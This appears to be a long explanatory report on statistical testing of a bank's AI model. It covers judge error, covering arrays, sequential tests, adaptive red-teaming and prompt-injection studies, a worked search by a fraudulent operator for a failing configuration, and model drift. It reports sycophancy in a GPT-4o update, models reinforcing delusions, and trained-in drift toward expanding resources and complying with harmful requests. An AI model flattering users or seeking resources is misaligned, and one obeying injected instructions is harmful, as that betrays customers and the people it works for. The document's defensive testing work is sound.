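The bank has to estimate s and c from conversations that people have also judged, and it is difficult to do this accurately enough. If it estimates a specificity of 98% by checking 200 good conversations, the sampling error in that estimate alone gives the corrected failure rate a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 hand-checked good conversations. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 labeled examples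 are enough for an interval ten points wide, but the judge in that case approves 30% of the answers. An interval that wide would be useless for checking a limit of 1%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes good from bad, because the denominator approaches zero. The same paper notes that a tester can reuse one set of hand-checked examples for several models only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. The bank would need the same assumption for its six rows, and it could fail because a judge might miss more failures in the short replies that setting E produces than in longer ones.

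For rare failures, it is more practical to have people check every flagged conversation. Without this check, even a perfect assistant would almost always fail the zero-failure test, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of good conversations has only a 0.2% chance of flagging none in 299. Checking the flags corrects these errors but doesn't find the failures the judge misses. For a limit of 1%, the bank needs 299 clean runs if the judge catches every failure, 332 if it catches 90%, and 598 if it catches half.

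### Arrays that cover each pair several times

Some covering arrays include every pair more than once. An array's index, written λ, is the minimum number of rows in which each combination appears. JMP gives an example with seven on/off settings, where six rows cover every pair at least once and eight cover every pair twice. For the bank's ten settings, a standard design with 12 rows covers every pair three times. Running the original six rows three times would take 18 runs and test each pair with fewer different combinations of the other settings.

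The saving grows with the size of the array. In *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, Calbert and Dougherty (2022) calculate that for 2,000 settings with seven values each, about 6.0 million rows are enough to cover every combination of values for any six settings once, and about 9.1 million are enough to cover each combination ten times.

Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2024) explain in *Detecting arrays for effects of multiple interacting factors* that an array with an index above 1 can still show whether a faulty combination is present when a few results are missing or wrong. If each pair appears in three rows and at most two results are wrong, a persistent fault still shows up in at least one row. Three rows work well for a fault that causes a failure nine times out of ten, because three independent rows would all miss it only once in a thousand times. But if a faulty pair causes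 a failure only 2% of the time, three rows catch it just 6% of the time.

For low failure rates, the bank can combine both methods. If it runs each of the 12 rows 50 times, every pair receives 150 runs. That gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when the average failure rate over the pair's three rows is 2%. This takes 600 runs, compared with 894 for the six-row array, but the bank learns less about each row, and a pair's average can obscure one bad configuration among two good ones.

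### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model. For the bank, a simple version would be

log-odds of failure = effect of the row + effect of the conversation

Analysts usually assume that the conversation effects follow a bell curve, whose width the model estimates from the data. Every row then contributes to the estimate of how difficult each conversation is, and repeated runs of the same conversation aren't counted as independent evidence. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes such a term for each prompt because the researchers ran the same prompts several times with and without web search.

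The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Results on the same table problem were more consistent than results on the same argument, but they varied more from one table problem to another. A tester who sees a similar pattern should use the next runs for new table problems and repeats of the same arguments.

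In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simple averages. NIST notes that mixed models need more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. The bank's simple version assumes that each conversation is equally difficult, in log-odds, under every row. This assumption would be wrong if a customer's claim to be a doctor caused failures only with setting H on. A bell curve may also fit the conversations' difficulty badly if a few conversations always fail and the rest never do. If a row has no failures, its estimated log-odds of failure have no lower limit unless the tester adds assumptions, so the zero-failure bound is safer there.

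### Stopping early

A tester who watches the results come in will be tempted to change the plan. Suppose the bank runs 299 conversations in one row, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473 because a test of that length allows one failure. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Sequential testing sets the rule for when to stop in advance. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that compares two possible rates after every run and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the bank wants to accept a configuration that fails 0.1% of the time and reject one that fails 1% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. The odds in favor of the higher rate start at 1. Each clean run multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, and each failure multiplies them by 10. The bank accepts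 the configuration if the odds fall to 1/19 and rejects it if they reach 19.

If no run fails, the bank can accept a configuration after 326 runs. One failure delays acceptance by about 255 runs, and a second failure within the first 185 runs leads to rejection. Testing a good configuration takes roughly 400 runs on average, compared with 628 under a fixed plan with the same error rates. The bank would save the most runs on very bad configurations, which it can reject after a few dozen.

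Wald's calculation requires the bank to choose both rates in advance, and it assumes a constant failure rate and independent runs. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many replies to a prompt a model can give before an unsafe one, and notes that replies are not always independent. The bank should therefore draw a new conversation for each run. If it works through its 200 conversations in order and then starts again, it will repeat the difficult ones and count them as new evidence.

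## Allowing for operators who search for a failing configuration

Suppose a software vendor sells the bank's assistant to hundreds of firms and lets each one set the ten switches. One customer is a fraudulent firm that wants the assistant to talk pensioners into transferring their savings. It will try configurations until it finds one that works.

If every failure had a persistent trigger of at most two values and runs were repeatable, passing the six tests in a covering array would rule out failures in all 1,024 configurations, so even a customer searching for a failing configuration would not find one.

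Search matters because small effects add up across many settings, one instruction can hide a failure that others cause, and the assistant's replies vary at random. The evidence that failures depend on only a few settings also comes largely from faults that people met in ordinary use. According to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, five of its six sets of failure data were naturally occurring.

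People do search for security flaws, and in conventional software those also tend to be triggered by only a few parameters. Besides the denial-of-service flaws in the NIST handbook, this seems to hold for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for some data. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Cybersecurity Testing* attributes over 90% of buffer overflows to a single parameter and the rest to two or three. These figures may overstate the share of simple flaws, though, because simple flaws are the easiest to find and report.

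### Average, worst case and repeated attempts

Suppose 1,023 of the configurations each fail in 0.1% of conversations and one fails in 40%. If customers use all of them equally, the average failure rate is 0.14%. Someone who has ten conversations, each with a randomly chosen configuration, has a 1.4% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 99.4% for someone who has all ten with the worst configuration.

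A low rate can also add up over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To keep that chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the vendor would need a failure rate of about 0.005% or less. Showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 58,400 runs of a single configuration without a failure.

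The right p for the formula depends on how the attacker chooses requests. If one of 1,000 different requests always succeeds and the others never do, the average success rate is again 0.1%. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success. One who picks a request at random each time has a 63% chance over 1,000 attempts, and one who tries every request is certain to succeed.

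Measuring p separately for each request causes a different error. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. In that case, the tester records a rate of zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, correct for this by estimating how success probabilities vary across requests. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that still resist after many attempts shrinks as a power of the number of attempts:

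R(N) ≈ R(n) × (n/N)^α

Here R(n) is the share of requests that resisted all n measured attempts, and α comes from the fitted curve. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will resist 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using 100 attempts per request to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 when they put each request's measured rate into the simple formula. The two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are old, but the statistical problem doesn't depend on the model.

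They also found that one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after 15. Likewise, the configuration that fails least often on a single attempt might not be the safest against someone who keeps trying.

### Learning from failed attempts

These calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing between attempts. An adaptive attacker uses each result to choose the next attempt, which works especially well when small effects add up, as in the earlier example with 20 settings.

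Suppose an operator in that example starts from a configuration with ten harmful values, which fails in 4.7% of conversations. Changing one setting moves the rate to either 7.6% or 2.9%, and the operator can tell which from 300 conversations about 96% of the time. After 20 such comparisons, or 6,000 conversations, the operator combines every change that raised the rate. The resulting configuration will most likely fail in more than 80% of conversations. A random draw of twenty configurations would include one that bad only about once in 2,500 draws.

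The search is easy because a change that raises the failure rate in one configuration raises it in all of them, so the operator can test changes separately. When a failure needs an exact pair of values, setting only one of them doesn't raise the failure rate, so the operator can't find the pair step by step, but a pairwise array is sure to include it. The array is therefore weakest against the failures that step-by-step search finds most easily. If some settings reverse the effects of others, the search can reach a configuration where no single change raises the failure rate, even though other configurations fail more often, and the operator may have to start again from a different one.

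An operator can also search for a failing configuration without bad intentions, for example when a firm tries many versions of its prompt and keeps whichever sells the most investment products. If misleading advice sells more of them, the firm may end up with an assistant that misleads people, even though nobody intended that.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive testers

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to prioritize higher-ranking instructions. Its score on a fixed internal test of prompt injection rose from 0.44 to a perfect 1.00. They then hired 127 remote workers to attack the model on a different set of tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, and let them refine their attempts. Workers who succeeded received a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of system and task type.

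| System | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| Trained model | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| Trained model with an output monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

Training clearly helped, but people still broke the trained model's rules in about one task in nine. The fixed test and the human test used different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't come only from adaptation. If attempts were independent, a 0.4% success rate per attempt would lead to a success in about 19% of tasks. The actual share was lower, probably because successes clustered in the easier tasks.

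Guo and colleagues also tested several added safeguards on fixed test sets. For the trained model, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in capability, and some safeguards made both worse. Yet an output monitor, a second check for broken rules in the reply, slowed an automated attacker that learned from its results. Human testers also succeeded less often with the monitor, although that difference could be due to chance. A vendor that relied on fixed tests might have discarded a safeguard that helps against people who adapt.

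*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks more directly. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defenses, was 21.7% with fixed attack texts and 41.8% with attacks that adapted to the defense. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Some defenses that looked strongest against the fixed texts let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated system for adaptive testing, also reports that adaptive tests found more failures than fixed tests on every target with a baseline. It cautions that broader safety claims need calibrated judges or human review.

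The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reached similar conclusions from experiments on agent hijacking (prompt injection against agents). It recommends adaptive evaluations and says that repeating attacks may give more realistic results. In its experiments, repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. CAISI later helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models.

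If adaptive testers find nothing, the vendor can't count each of their attempts as a separate clean run. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person tried.

One such trial can still provide strong evidence. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign has a 90% chance of producing a harmful result if the system is unsafe and a 10% chance if its risk is acceptable. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. A fixed test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign had an 85% chance of producing a harmful result even when the risk is acceptable, finding nothing would lower the odds by a factor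 of only 1.5.

Testers therefore need to know how often their method finds a problem that exists. Kaur recommends trying the method on a reference model known to have the problem. The vendor could include a configuration known to make unauthorized transfers and see how many of its testers find it.

### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 prompts

If operators can write their own prompts, the vendor can't test every configuration, but it may be able to use a sample to estimate how likely the worst one is to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of many inputs was to produce a bad output, even if none had done so. They then forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of inputs.

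Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one input in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten inputs in the sample with the highest failure probabilities, then extrapolate to larger n.

For example, suppose the vendor samples 1,000 system prompts. One in 100 has a failure rate of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 1%. The values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail about 4.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

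Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated requests for each. For four Claude models that are now old, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

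The average error across all settings corresponds to a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must often have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

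Another of their experiments is closer to the vendor's problem. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the sample had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a vendor would most need a forecast.

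For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. A vendor without access to token probabilities would have to run each prompt many times. In their smaller experiment with repeated sampling, predictions of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample. It can forecast the worst of 100,000 prompts that ordinary operators write, but not what one operator will find by revising the same prompt a hundred times to make the model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberate optimization can find failures too rare to occur in practice. A failure found this way may therefore not predict ordinary use, but a fraudulent operator would deploy the failing prompt on purpose.

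### Security flaws that covering arrays have found

Combinatorial testing has found flaws that attackers could use. *Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, Leithner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of applying high-strength arrays to cybersecurity. NIST lists dozens of vulnerabilities in an industrial web application, and flaws in cryptographic software that combinatorial methods detected with 1/700 of the tests exhaustive testing would need.

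*TLS-Anvil* (Maehren, Nieting and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 widely used implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. Trying every combination could have required up to 18.7 million variations of a single server test. With arrays of strength 3, testing one library took between 6 and 67 hours. The tests found three vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit immediately, one of which someone else had already reported, and five problems that affected cryptographic operations.

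Several features made TLS suitable. Its settings, such as the protocol version and encryption method, have listed values, and Maehren and colleagues scanned each library to see which ones it supported. They excluded combinations that would change what a value meant. For instance, an RSA signature is valid only with an RSA certificate, so a test that paired it with another kind of certificate would fail for the wrong reason.

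The list also included hostile input, such as a parameter for the position at which a test corrupted a message's authentication code, which is supposed to reveal tampering. Where a parameter had too many possible values, the researchers chose those most likely to expose a fault. People still had to make that choice, but a TLS message has a defined structure, whereas a fraudulent operator can write anything in a system prompt.

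The researchers based most of their 408 test templates on explicit requirements in the TLS standards, which defined what counted as a failure. Earlier projects had compared each library with a reference implementation and flagged many correct responses as faults, because TLS often allows more than one valid reply. A bank's assistant can reply acceptably in far more ways, and there is no comparable standard for judging its replies.

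These results show that covering arrays can find exploitable flaws, but not that they find all of them. For example, Maehren and colleagues left out timing attacks and changes to the structure of certificates. The vendor can use their approach for the parts of the assistant that most resemble TLS, such as the server that carries out transfers. "Reject any transfer without a valid confirmation" is an exact rule, and the tester can list missing, expired and altered confirmations as values.

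### Making the search harder

The vendor can also limit what operators can try. A usage policy that forbids fraud gives the vendor grounds to close an account, though it doesn't change the assistant's failure rate. How much the policy helps depends on whether the vendor notices the search.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the vendor detects each unsuccessful attempt with probability d and then closes the account. The chance that the operator ever succeeds is

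p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of succeeding and nothing is detected, an operator with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. Detecting 1% of unsuccessful attempts lowers the chance of succeeding before being detected to 9%, and detecting 5% lowers it to 2%. But an operator who can open ten accounts has a better than 60% chance even if the vendor detects 1%. Identity checks therefore matter, because they make it harder to return under another name.

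Rate limits without detection only delay the search. At 50 conversations a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days, and the chance of success is still 63%. A strict limit also hinders honest operators, since the bank needs at least 1,794 conversations for its six-row test. Honest operators and those searching for a failure may both send the assistant fraudulent requests and compare configurations, so their test traffic can look much the same. The vendor could give verified firms a larger allowance and review any configuration before it reaches real customers.

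Restricted templates limit the configurations an operator can search. If the vendor offers 40 fixed configurations instead of a text box, it can run each one 299 times, for a total of 11,960 conversations, which supports a 1% limit on the failure rate of each configuration that passes. The vendor can withdraw the worst configurations, and operators can't create new ones by rewording a sentence. A fraudulent firm could still put instructions in its own help pages, so the vendor would have to control those pages as well or disconnect the search tool.

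The vendor or the model's provider can place rules above the prompts that operators write, but models don't always give those rules priority. In OpenAI's tests, training by Guo and colleagues raised compliance from 84% to 95% when users contradicted the provider's rules, and from 83% to 95% when users contradicted the operator's. When the operator contradicted the provider, compliance was 86% before and after training. The tests used difficult conversations from earlier attempts to break OpenAI's models, so the failure rate should be lower in normal use, but a hostile operator would write similar prompts.

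## Keeping test results valid when the model changes

Suppose the bank finishes its tests in March and the assistant passes. In April, the provider retrains the model but keeps its name. The bank's prompt and tools haven't changed, but its test results are for the old version of the assistant, which customers can no longer use.

In conventional software, a security claim refers to an exact version. Anyone can check which version they have by computing a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents do. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a hosted model's name only directs a request to a service. The provider can change any part of that service without changing the name.

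### What can change behind one name

| Part | Can the bank pin it? | Can the bank see a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers set by training) | if the provider offers a dated version | if the provider announces it |
| Provider's hidden instructions | no | rarely |
| Provider's safety filters | no | only through their effects |
| Serving software and hardware | no | only through their effects |
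| Defaults, such as how long the model reasons | often, by stating the value in each request | often, in release notes |
| Tools | its own, but not always a supplier's | its own |
| Retrieved content | for tests, by saving a copy | on its own pages |
| The bank's system prompt | yes | yes |

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can also pin the weights, safety filters and serving software, and no provider adds hidden instructions. With a hosted model, the bank can usually only request a dated version, and parts of the system can still change even though the name suggests otherwise.

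OpenAI used to return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed. The dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024 returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for 18.8% of replies. GPT-4.1, requested by its undated name, returned 223 different fingerprints.

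A new fingerprint doesn't prove that behavior changed, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the fingerprint covers and the change may reflect a harmless difference between servers. But the bank can't use a new fingerprint to confirm that it still has the system it tested, and OpenAI's newer interface doesn't provide fingerprints. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, treats the date of a run as part of the measured system, along with the model version, and the bank should also record the date of each test run.

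### Changes that outsiders noticed

In an early measurement from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared GPT-4 in March and June. The share of its code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). That share would also fall if the model wrote equally good code but put extra text around it, so the figure doesn't show that GPT-4 got worse at programming. Either way, a company's software would have broken if it ran the replies directly.

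On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

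Evaluations of the GPT-4o update before its release generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with a different system prompt, and the old model again.

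Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found an even larger change under one model name. They ran 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user brought up delusions, mania or conspiracy theories. For the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest", they compared their October 2025 results with those of an August benchmark, using the same 14 opening prompts. In August, harmful behavior such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behavior such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Different people ran the two tests, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed, which suggests that the procedure didn't cause the reversal. A name ending in "latest" implies that the model may change, but few operators would expect a reversal within two months.

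Behavior can also shift within weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports drift in chatbots' scores for presidential actions before the November 2026 midterm elections. After 25 days, the average drift was 0.46 to 0.62 points for Gemini and the Claude models, and 1.0 point for Mistral, which had changed its system. By comparison, different models' scores on the same day typically differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points. The chatbots could search the web, so the news may explain part of the drift.

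A model's behavior can change even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in its serving software in August and September 2025. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one tester could have collected a batch of degraded replies while another saw none. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform, which offers the same model, so test results from one platform may not hold on another.

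A second fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had hidden a deeper bug that sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Defaults can change too. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the coding agent's default reasoning effort on March 4, 2026, to make it respond faster, and restored it on April 7 after complaints. Another change, on March 26, contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning for the rest of any session that had been idle for over an hour. Neither problem affected companies that called the models through the API. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change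 to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing what each line contributes.

Undated names also make research hard to repeat. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether models grant a request more often after refusing a larger one. Claude Opus 5 granted the smaller request in 65.8% of cases after refusing the larger one, compared with 29.3% when asked directly. But eight of the nine model names in the study didn't refer to a fixed version, so anyone who repeats it will test whatever versions those names refer to by then. If the effect has disappeared, they won't be able to tell whether the original finding was wrong, their method differed or the provider changed the model.

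### Which rows to run again

Software teams can often avoid rerunning every test after a change, because their tools record which functions each test runs. If a programmer edits the function that calculates transfer fees, the team reruns the tests that use it. The other results remain valid as long as the edit doesn't affect data or settings that other functions share.

The bank can do something similar for optional parts of the assistant. If it changes the help search (G), it has to rerun only tests 1, 3 and 6 of its six-row table. In tests 2, 4 and 5, the search is off and the model receives the same text as before, so those results remain valid as long as the model is unchanged. Rewording the instruction for short replies (E) affects only tests 1, 3 and 4. The bank has to repeat every conversation in those tests, because the new sentence is part of the text the model receives for every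 reply.

The model uses its weights to compute every reply, so new weights affect all six rows. No record shows which conversations a retrained model will handle differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also made it say, in reply to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. Other researchers found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

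Kaplan deliberately produced such drift by training two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more inclined to expand their own resources and to comply with harmful requests. But the overall score didn't change in a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behavior. The bank should therefore compare mistaken transfers, needless refusals and other failures separately.

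Reasoning hid much of the drift in one model, Qwen3.5-9B. With reasoning on, it answered like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A bank that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could expose a change that its tests missed. Kaplan's models were small and the training was deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often a provider's ordinary updates have this effect.

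### Comparing the old version with the new one

A retest can follow five steps:

1. Pin everything that can be pinned, and save the full text, model name and date of every run.
2. Keep a fixed set of conversations, with saved copies of the help pages they use.
3. Run the old version twice and compare the results. Kaplan calls this a null test, and any difference it shows is noise.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same conversations, during the same days if the provider still offers both.
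5. Compare the results conversation by conversation, with the same judge for both versions.

Using the same judge matters because its biases largely cancel out if they affect both versions equally. If the bank switches to a new judge model at the same time, it can't tell which change affected the failure rate. It should also keep some conversations away from the people who write the prompt, because otherwise they may gradually fit the prompt to the fixed set.

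Chishti and colleagues propose that operators set a limit for each category of risk and block any new version that exceeds one. They tried this by hand on seven Claude models with 25 coding prompts. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, while tasks that required a strict data format changed more. One function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign that the provider had silently changed something. With only three to five runs per prompt, the failure could also have been chance. A null test would have shown how often results flip when nothing has changed.

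The number of runs depends on the smallest change that matters to the bank. Let p₀ be the old failure rate and p₁ the new one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses a standard formula for the number of runs of each version:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z_β is 1.282 for a 10% risk of missing a real increase. For a rise from 1% to 3%, this gives

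n = 8.564 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 835

The bank would expect about 8 failures from the old version and 25 from the new one. Because these counts are small, an exact test would be safer than the formula's approximation, and it needs roughly a tenth more runs. The table shows how quickly the required number of runs grows for smaller changes.

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Runs per version, 80% chance of detection | Runs per version, 90% chance of detection |
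|---|---|---|
| 5% | 222 | 308 |
| 3% | 603 | 835 |
| 2% | 1,824 | 2,527 |
| 1.5% | 6,103 | 8,453 |

If the failure rate rises equally in all six rows of the array, the bank can spread the 835 runs across them. If it triples in only one row, the average over the six rises from 1% to 1.33%, and detecting that takes about 17,800 runs per version. Testing each row separately takes only 7,908 runs per version, or 1,318 per row, with the allowed false-alarm risk divided by six.

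Running the same conversations on both versions can reduce these numbers, because only conversations whose result changes show a difference between the versions. Suppose every conversation that failed before still fails, and another 2% now fail too. Five new failures with no improvements are then enough evidence, because if changes were equally likely in either direction, all five would be failures only 3% of the time. About 400 conversations give a 90% chance of seeing at least five. If failures are independent between the two versions, pairing doesn't help and the bank still needs about 840 conversations, and real assistants fall somewhere between these two cases.

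If the bank cares only whether the new version stays below a fixed limit, it can repeat the zero-failure test without comparing the new version to the old one. But an assistant that used to fail 0.1% of the time and now fails 0.8% of the time may still pass a test with a 1% limit.

### AgentAssay's three verdicts

AgentAssay, a free software package that Bhardwaj published in March 2026, automates comparisons of this kind. It gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs. After 50 or 100 runs, the confidence interval extends below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. After 200 runs, the verdict is pass. When comparing two versions, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the tester chose. It reports a pass only if the test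 had enough runs to detect such a drop.

Bhardwaj found that stopping a test as soon as the evidence is sufficient cut the average number of runs from 100 to 22 and the average cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064, across three kinds of agent and four models. But every agent passed every time, so the experiment didn't test how well the method catches a bad one. The baseline of 100 runs is also meant for detecting drops of about ten percentage points. An assistant that fails 3% of the time has a 51% chance of passing 22 runs in a row. To distinguish a 3% failure rate from a known rate of 1% with the same error risks, the sequential method needs at least 111 runs without a failure.

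AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of runs, which summarize features such as length, steps and tool use. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints detected behavioral changes 86% of the time, while comparing pass/fail results never did. Since the experiment included no known regression, the 86% figure doesn't show whether the detected changes would have mattered to a user.

The paper's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analyzing stored runs instead of making new ones. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this can't show whether a new version got worse, because the new version has no stored runs. Reusing the old version's stored runs can still halve the number of new runs a comparison needs, but the comparison then can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the serving software since those runs were recorded.

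### Triggers and an expiry date

The bank should repeat the full array when any of the following happens:

- the provider replaces the model or retires the pinned version
- the bank moves to another hosting platform
- the bank or the provider changes how much the model reasons
- the bank edits text that appears in every configuration
- a small set of conversations, run every day, shows more failures than the null test would explain
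- a customer or the provider reports a failure that the tests should have caught

Daily checks work better for sudden, large failures than for small changes, which they are slow to reveal. At 50 conversations a day, the bank needs 17 days to collect 835 runs. A faulty update could be released and withdrawn in that time, as GPT-4o's was within a week.

Some changes trigger none of these alarms, so the bank's claim also needs an expiry date. It could read: "On March 3, with this model version and these prompts, each of the six tested configurations failed less than 1% of the time on conversations like these. This claim is valid until June 3 or the first alarm, whichever comes first." No study shows how quickly such a claim becomes unreliable, so the bank must use its judgment to set the period. Three months may be reasonable for a dated model version. For a model name without a date, the drift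 researchers measured after 25 days is a reason to allow no more than a month, and less if the assistant can move money.

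## What covering arrays have found when used on AI models

If the bank has to repeat its tests every few months, it matters whether a covering array finds more failures than the same number of tests chosen another way. That depends on which combinations make the model fail. Researchers can compare the two methods by running every combination, recording the failures, and checking which ones each smaller set of tests would have caught.

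### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. They took 1,500 questions from three public collections and altered the images and the question text, separately and together. The image changes were blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast. The text changes were typing errors, neighboring-key errors, characters that text-recognition software tends to confuse, spacing and punctuation, and capitalization. Each kind of change came in four strengths, so every question had 20 altered images, 20 altered texts and 400 combinations of the two. Including the original, each question had 441 versions, and the models produced more than 2.6 million responses in total.

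In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the image was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained a few confused characters. With both changes at once, it answered "Brown".

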